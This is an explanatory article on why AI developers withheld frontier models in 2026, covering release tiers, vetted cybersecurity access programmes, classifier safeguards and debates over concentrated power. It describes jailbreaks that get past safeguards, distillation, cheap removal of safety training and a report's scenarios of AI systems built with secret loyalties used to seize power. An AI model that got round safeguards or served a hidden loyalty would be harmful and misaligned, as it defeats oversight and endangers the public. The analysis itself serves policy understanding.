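# AI models withheld on safety grounds: who holds the capability and who decides on access

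## What withholding a model means and how it became common in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise contracts and plan laboratory experiments because its developer trained it on a very wide range of material rather than for a single job. Few companies can afford to build one. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models and Google the Gemini models.

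Withholding is a developer's decision not to offer a finished model to the general public. The developer's staff still use the model, and selected customers or government agencies may use it too. The practice is older than 2026. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher among systems that nobody outside their developers could access. In 2026 the practice spread to the strongest models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to chosen partners in June. In September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

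### Why one model serves both defence and attack

Most of these decisions were based on concerns about computer security. All large software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Defenders look for these flaws to repair them and attackers look for them to use them, but both do the same work. They read the code, guess where it fails, and write a small program that triggers the failure, which proves that the flaw is real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Biology raises the same difficulty, because skill that helps a drug researcher may also help someone who wants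 to make a weapon.

The usual name for this property is "dual use". In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that it applies to modifying a system as well as using it, since people can alter a system that its makers designed only for good purposes. Shevlane also concluded that no partial release can limit people to beneficial uses. Microsoft researchers, for example, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had the complete system.

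### The release options

Shevlane proposed an alternative called structured access, in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets other people send requests to it. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, its parameters or "weights", and anyone who holds the file can copy it. Structured access lets people use the model without holding the file. It needs controls on use, which determine who may ask for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the rules on use.

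A year later Solaiman, at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and research, but they give the developer less control over the risks. The levels mainly describe how users get access to the software. The disputes of 2026 are more about who the users are and which requests are allowed, so the options below, listed from most closed to most open, differ slightly from Solaiman's levels.

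Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, including for building the next model. Outsiders can study the model only if the company lets them, and at the far end of Solaiman's scale they do not know it exists. Anthropic has started to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. A company can release an internal model or switch it off at any time, but what the model has already done is harder to undo, especially if it has helped build its successor. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training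 each model that advances the frontier before using it for such research, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Keeping models internal also creates an internal–external gap, the difference in capability between the best model a lab uses itself and the best one the public can use. This gap now appears to be wide. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years.

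Vetted access means that only people or organisations approved by the developer or a government may use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and for life scientists. Governments also influence who gets access. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the request of the US government, and Fortune (2026) reported a June executive order under which companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model. Approved users can study the model's behaviour on their own problems, while everyone else depends on what those users and the developer choose to publish. Shevlane suggested giving trusted researchers more access by letting them send the developer a tool for analysing the model's inner workings and get back only the results.

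A developer can withdraw vetted users' access immediately if the model stays on servers it controls. A government can also force a developer to withdraw access, as the US did in June when its export controls interrupted access to Claude Mythos 5. Sending the model file to selected users is much less secure because, as Solaiman notes, the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass it on.

Safeguarded general release is public release with filters that block or redirect requests in dangerous fields. The filters are usually classifiers, programs trained to recognise a risky request or answer. Anthropic's Fable models are released this way and are the same underlying models as the Mythos ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that a weaker model answers most of the requests that Fable 5 blocks. Two such versions of one model would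 have the same place on Solaiman's scale, although they differ in the capabilities at issue. Anyone can use and study a safeguarded model outside the blocked fields. They can also study the filters by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards are meant to block. The developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model later, but it cannot take back answers that people have already obtained through a jailbreak.

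With unrestricted hosted access, anyone may send any request to a model on the developer's servers. This point on the scale is uncommon in practice. Even with GPT-3, which Shevlane used as the early example of structured access, OpenAI banned spam and judged sensitive applications case by case. Outsiders with unrestricted access can test a model as widely as they wish and sometimes infer facts about how it was built, but they cannot inspect its internals. The developer can still shut the service down. By then, some users may have copied part of the model's capability through distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate its outputs. Distillation is also possible under safeguarded release, and limits on the number of requests per user slow it down.

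Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. Google Cloud promotes one such model, Gemma 4, to companies and public agencies that want to adapt a model and run it under their own control. This option lets outsiders study a model more deeply than any other here, because they can examine its inner workings directly, though they need enough computing power and may still lack the training data. It is also the only option here that a developer cannot reverse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that after release the developer can no longer monitor use, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or retire the model. Safety training then offers little protection. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid it in Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

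A model's weights can also become public without the developer intending it. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Every closed option therefore stays reversible only while the weights are secure.

### Three meanings of "not ready"

A developer that withholds a model often says it is too early to release it. That can mean any of three things, which call for very different remedies: the model's safeguards are inadequate, society's defences are inadequate, or certain users cannot be trusted.

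In November 2026, Anthropic cited inadequate safeguards as its reason for withholding models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop). Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. A developer can solve this engineering problem alone by improving the filters, testing them against attacks, and releasing the model when they withstand those attacks. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. That account fits this meaning of "not ready" well and the other two rather poorly.

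Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April in large part because society's defences were not ready. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models before long. A better filter on Claude would not stop an attacker from finding flaws with a different model. The software itself has to be repaired, and its maintainers can do that faster with the model. Anthropic therefore gave it to selected organisations first. This gives approved defenders a head start, meaning a period in which they have the capability before others obtain its equal. The length of the head start depends at least as much on Anthropic's competitors as on Anthropic, and it is of little use to maintainers who cannot keep up with the repairs.

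A company may also withhold a model because it distrusts particular users. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic turned away firms controlled by the People's Republic of China. This objection concerns who the customer is, so it calls for checks on identity, ownership and purpose. Stronger filters or fully repaired software would not resolve it, nor would time alone. A company's engineers also have no special authority on which countries or firms deserve trust.

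One announcement can mix these meanings. In April, Anthropic cited both unrepaired software and safeguards it had yet to develop. When it released Fable 5 in June, its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the company had gained confidence in its guardrails. Her statement addresses the concern about safeguards, but not whether the software had been repaired.

### Events from April 2026

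The table includes one delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It differs from the other events because it postpones a model that does not yet exist rather than withholding a finished one.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gives it to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Nolan |
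| June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary early government access to new models | Fortune |
| June | US export controls interrupt access to Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners | Fortune |
| 30 September | Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the public | AFP |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands vetted access for security professionals to three tiers | Anthropic |
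| November | Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations | Anthropic |
| 24 November | Axios reports a debate in the labs about ending public release of future frontier models | Mills |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses a pause in general release of new frontier models | CyberScoop |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining its next model | Lotz |

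### Who chooses the users

Every option short of open weights leaves somebody in charge of access. Shevlane anticipated the objection that this concentrates power in the developers, and replied that publication does not spread that power, because it lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives nobody a say over how others use it. On this view, sharing the power to decide means placing developers' choices under rules that governments or independent bodies set.

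Some people already use the withheld capabilities, and several parties could decide who gets access. Toh and Jain name developers, regulators and independent evaluation bodies, and prefer the last. OpenAI wrote in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Later that month, OpenAI complied when the US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

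## The case for letting developers hold models back

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that someone else should eventually have a say over access. Anthropic suggested when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might take over this kind of security work "in the medium term". The developers' case for deciding in the meantime starts from the fact that no such body existed. A developer learns what a new model can do before anyone else does, and someone has to decide at that point who may use it.

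### What the developers argue

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the model's security skills to general training in coding, reasoning and acting without supervision, rather than to training for security work. An outsider who read the training plan could easily have missed them. Anthropic found them by testing the model, which no one else had.

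A developer also sees how people use its models. Anthropic keeps all requests to its Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days, partly to detect attackers who split a harmful task into many harmless-looking requests. A regulator who sees only published test results would miss such attacks.

Developers also argue that releasing a model too early is harder to undo than withholding it for too long. A company can release a withheld model later, but if it switches off a released one, attackers still know the flaws they found with it, and competitors keep whatever they copied through distillation. This argument weakens once another company offers an equally capable model, because withholding then prevents much less harm.

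Anthropic gave defenders a head start because it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company added that most of the time in security work now went to confirming flaws, reporting them and repairing the software, rather than finding the flaws.

Amodei also makes an argument about competitors that he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that competitors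 copy the racing as well as the safety practices, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

The timing of OpenAI's restricted releases does not fit Amodei's effect well. OpenAI started its programme for vetted security workers in February, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

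### Project Glasswing step by step

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, bringing the total to about 50. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

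The partners searched their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Some also used the model for penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to see whether the attack works. For unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Anthropic can later use it to prove that it knew about a flaw when it published the hash, without revealing the flaw to attackers. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

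Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million because they covered its own service at its own prices. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

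In April Anthropic explained its choice of partners only in general terms, saying that the partners' systems made up a very large part of what attackers could target. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through an existing programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations lobbied for access over the next two months. Urwin's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (2026) says that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup reportedly received access for testing after US officials urged it.

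On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing and gave a clearer test for choosing them. Each new partner had to have code that, if successfully attacked, could lead to catastrophe. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

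Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. An attacker who takes over a partner's account also gains access to the model, and unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor on the day of its launch. Partners also signed confidentiality agreements that initially stopped them from sharing what they learned about threats with outsiders. In May, Urwin reports, Anthropic told them they could share findings, particularly with smaller companies that might have the same flaws.

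Even after the expansion, the programme reached only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Many of the new partners were therefore suppliers whose code other organisations rely on, so one repair could protect all of a supplier's customers. This is a sensible use of scarce access, but it does little for organisations that wrote their own software or install updates late.

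### One model, two products

A week after the expansion, on 9 June, Anthropic released the model behind both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The public version had new safeguards, while the version for Glasswing partners had the cybersecurity safeguards removed.

Fable's classifiers screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the requests they flag, and the user receives a notice. This protects against misuse because Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk tasks, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. People whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer.

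Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. But the rate of switching varied widely between users, because Anthropic could not yet confidently separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology and so sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A biologist would therefore encounter the filter far more often than a lawyer.

Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. This counts against the idea that developers know their own models best, since a small outside team got further than the testers Anthropic paid. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal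 jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that its staff can spot an attacker before the damage spreads.

The arrangement depends heavily on these filters. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, points out that Anthropic had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous to release. If users can easily get past the filters, they have access to that model.

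On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June, it said its safeguards were robust enough. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the unsolved problem was precision. In the first, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. It then released Fable with strong but crude filters, and admitted that they blocked too much. Still, the first statement gave readers little reason to expect a public release within a week.

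Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 often differ only slightly in performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and it attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Anthropic can also remove one set of filters and keep another. It planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry filters.

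### Who may apply, and who is refused

Anthropic gradually moved from hand-picking partners to taking applications. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes an intermediate step, which let business customers use Mythos 5 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, under rules set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

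| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack code | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
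| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The higher tiers require evidence of professional standing. For example, a testing firm can show a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Applicants for the two higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

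These rules favour established firms, though independent researchers can get access at the lowest tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and keep using the public models in the meantime. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information, but it does not promise to explain a refusal, and the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

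OpenAI began with a broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog, while Anthropic had about 50 partners. On 7 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

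OpenAI illustrates its levels of access with a known flaw in a popular web-programming tool. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw and offers defensive help instead. For an approved defender, it writes the program and tests it in a closed setting, but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live website. OpenAI applies stricter identity checks and monitoring to GPT-5.5-Cyber's users, and says its safeguards still block password theft and attacks on other people's systems.

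Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and about two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, with filters. Testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Each company knew its own model well, so the different decisions probably came from how far each trusted its filters and how much risk it would accept. A developer's technical knowledge does not settle either judgement.

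OpenAI has since renamed its programme Daybreak, with tiers called Blue and Red. Individual applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen security more widely. The last criterion leaves a lot of room for judgement. When the filter blocks an ordinary user's request, OpenAI tells them the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk and gives them a link to apply.

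A rejected applicant may not learn why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user describes passing the identity check and then being told that the account was either unverified or ineligible. The user says that support staff could neither find out what was wrong nor pass the case on, and that Anthropic's programme granted approval instantly. This is one person's experience and may reflect a software fault, but an applicant in that position cannot tell whether they have been refused.

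### The November pause

The release pause that Amodei disclosed on 30 November delayed some launches. He made ending it conditional on better misuse classifiers but gave no date. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, he also gave no measure of how good the classifiers must be, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

Some press reports confused this pause with the delay to pretraining and described a six-week delay to a release. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the six weeks apply only to pretraining, which is delayed until January to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. The release pause could therefore end before January or last well beyond it. Customers keep the models they already have (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

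### Is safety a cover for something else?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". According to Urwin, he argued on a podcast that the limited release was an excuse to concentrate technology and power. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and it soon gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a restricted group of its own. Altman could still be right, so it helps to ask what each suspected motive would lead a company to do.

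Outside tests suggest that Anthropic did not exaggerate the danger for publicity. Urwin reports that a UK government department found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously tested, and that Mozilla used an early version to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. But a true warning can also be good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* concludes that Anthropic's caution may be justified but "has elements of a publicity stunt", and compares it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. The article adds that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model was ahead of the competition.

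A company short of computing power would have a reason other than safety to limit access to a model. In the spring, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US government opposed wider access to Mythos because Anthropic lacked computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The spokesperson was referring to adding more companies to a small programme. Serving the general public takes far more computing power, and Anthropic did face limits there. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would restore the model as a standard feature when capacity allowed.

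Scarce computing power may therefore have been one reason Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to everyone in April, but it does not explain the later arrangement well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so Anthropic saves little or no computing power by denying a customer the unfiltered version. A company that is only short of capacity can raise prices or limit usage, as Anthropic did with subscriptions, without checking customers' passports.

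Commercial advantage is harder to rule out. A company seeking it would favour large customers, charge for access and keep competitors out. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large companies, and Axios observed that selective access let both labs keep dangerous capabilities from attackers while earning money from them. But Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to Google, which makes the competing Gemini models. Anthropic's resale rules are stronger evidence of a commercial motive. It sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, but does not yet accept applications from security firms that want to let their own customers send requests directly to a model with reduced safeguards. This restriction has a good safety reason, because such a product would give unvetted people access to the model, but it also protects Claude Security from some competition.

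The timing of the June announcements fits both explanations. The Next Web notes that Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on 1 June, called for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June and released Fable on 9 June. A company preparing to go public benefits from both a reputation for caution and a popular new product, so investors' wishes could explain either the call for a slowdown or the release.

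Decisions that cost money are more informative about a developer's motives. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. Investors did not treat the November announcement as bad news, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about motives, and a delay can reduce sales even if shareholders like it.

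How the release pause ends will be better evidence. If Anthropic releases the models only after publishing tests that show the new classifiers withstand attacks the old ones did not, its stated reason will look sound. If it resumes releases soon after a competitor's launch without publishing such results, commercial pressure will be the more likely explanation.

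## The case for wide access

The leading critics of withholding models mostly accept that the developers are sincere. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, presents Anthropic as well-meaning. The software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. Both argue that restriction will do more harm in the long run than the misuse it prevents, because even a company that is honest about its model's dangers can gain too much power by controlling who uses it.

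### Open weights, public access and wider vetting

Calls for wide access can mean three things. Some critics want developers to publish their models' weights. Others want the public to be able to use the strongest models on the developers' servers. A more modest demand is that developers approve many more users, even if they keep vetting them.

Only open weights would let people run Mythos 5 without any filters or monitoring. Fable 5 already gives the public hosted access to the same underlying model, except in the blocked fields. Wider vetting would extend the programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI already run.

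Open weights do not always give people more access. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a model from people's ability to use it. A hospital without suitable computers gains little from published weights, but it could use the same model on the developer's servers. It would then depend on the developer, which could raise the price, read its requests or end the service.

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges governments not to restrict open models prematurely. More than 150 companies signed it in July, including OpenAI and eight of Project Glasswing's eleven original partners, one of which is Google. OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their own best models closed because the letter does not ask anyone to publish a particular model. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard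 questions* that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models but none is strong enough to develop its own chips. He still thinks having many models may reduce the concentration of power.

### How exclusive use becomes power

Konwinski compares AI with railways, electricity and the internet, which changed who could take part in the economy. A company with the best model can sell services that its competitors cannot match. It can spend the income on computing power for the next model and use the current model to help build it. Researchers who want to work with the strongest systems must then join one of a few companies or ask them for permission. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that three providers already handle about 88% of the requests that US companies' working software sends to AI models. Its author works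 for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models. The figure covers models that customers can already buy, so it does not measure the effect of withholding.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 gave the critics a clearer example. Fable told users when it switched to a weaker model, except when its filters suspected distillation, so a researcher could get worse answers without knowing why. The Stimson Center reports that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. The reversal shows that public criticism can restrain a developer, but only after users have noticed what it is doing.

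*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives a more precise account of political and military power. It starts from the fact that anyone who tries to seize power needs other people's help. A general needs soldiers who obey, and a president who defies the courts needs officials who carry out illegal orders. Any of these people can refuse, resign or warn others. A leader with money can pay for more staff, but each new recruit might do the same.

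AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials removes the need for their cooperation. The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later use, such as military robots. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at developing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

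Exclusive access is the danger most closely related to withholding. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so whoever controls it has something like a large staff of leading experts who work quickly and whose work few other people see. Opponents with weaker models would struggle to discover what the holder was planning or defend against it. If the holder also uses the model to build its successor, a small lead could become a large one.

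Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These proposals mainly support wider vetted access. For example, a legislature's investigators could use the same model as the government they oversee, without anyone publishing the weights.

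Power could also shift to AI companies without anyone plotting to seize it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes governments that come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. It adds that companies may develop tools for intelligence analysis and cyberattack that rival those of states, without the democratic checks that states face.

The coup scenario requires much more than the skill at finding software flaws that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Sharing a model also protects against some dangers better than others. A group planning a coup may fail if its opponents have equally good AI, but someone who wants to start an epidemic does not have to overcome anyone else's AI. Wider access could therefore reduce the danger from powerful people while increasing it from everyone else.

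Amodei partly shares the critics' fear of exclusive access. In a July statement of Anthropic's position on open weights, he wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He proposes keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation, but neither measure would address the concentration of power inside the United States.

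Some people need open weights in particular. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. A company that hosts the model can read her requests, and a government can demand them. Vetting would make this worse, since she would first have to prove who she is. A model on her own computer avoids both problems. But she doesn't need a model that can break into a power grid, and Amodei also calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Gladstein makes a strong argument against banning open weights, but it gives little reason to publish the weights of Mythos. He also admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

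### Whether many users find more faults

The open letter's signatories argue that a broad community will find faults that a single company misses. Konwinski makes the same point about research, noting that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and correct mistakes. The argument covers both faults that a model helps people find in ordinary software and faults in the model itself.

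For ordinary software, the best-known evidence is the 271 Firefox bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, uses them to argue against the US government order that interrupted access to Anthropic's strongest models in June. He cites more than 80 security leaders who called the shutdown reckless, and argues that openness favours defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. But Mozilla found those bugs through early access that Anthropic had approved. Its success is good evidence for giving more maintainers access to a hosted model, but it is weaker evidence for giving everybody access, and it doesn't show that defenders need the weights.

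Flaws in the model itself give more support to public access. Anthropic's paid testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release. Three days after the release, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, according to the Stimson Center. Anthropic said that other public models had the same weakness and called the jailbreak narrow, so it may not contradict the earlier tests. Even so, outsiders without the model's weights found a problem that prompted a government order. Researchers studying how a model works internally need deeper access, through published weights or an arrangement with the developer.

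The open letter compares open models with open-source software, whose published code many people can inspect and repair. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that the comparison fails because users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. Repairs are also less effective for open models. Users of ordinary software have good reason to install a repair, but someone who wants a dangerous model will keep it even after the developer publishes a safer version. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but still expect defenders to gain more from them than attackers do.

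Amodei doubts that this holds in every field. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that rushed Covid-19 vaccines into production, as an example of how slow even a fast defence is. Krikorian's claim about defenders is most plausible for software, where one repair can protect millions of machines within days. It doesn't carry over to biology, and a general-purpose model may be capable in both fields. Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models before release, open and closed, so that decisions rest on evidence. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure. That view is compatible with such testing as long as the rules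 do not single out open models.

### Repairing weak systems first

Once maintainers have repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, attackers can't exploit it, whichever models they can use. The Stimson Center's "resilience-first" strategy is based on this reasoning, and would put money and political effort into repairing software and protecting infrastructure ahead of controlling access. Restricting a model protects against that model for a limited time, while a repair also protects against later models and human attackers.

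According to Krikorian, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May, and maintainers had repaired 97 of them, about 6%. Most of the flaws did not come with a working attack. The projects lacked people to judge the reports and write the repairs. The Stimson Center adds that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, while setting up a system to screen new models.

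These facts show that repair needs more money, but not that restriction took the money away. The Stimson Center gives no evidence that the administration would have spared CISA if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. Anthropic both restricted the model and gave cash and usage credits to the people doing repairs. Attention is harder to measure than money, and the Stimson Center may be right that officials find it easier to argue about access than to fund maintenance.

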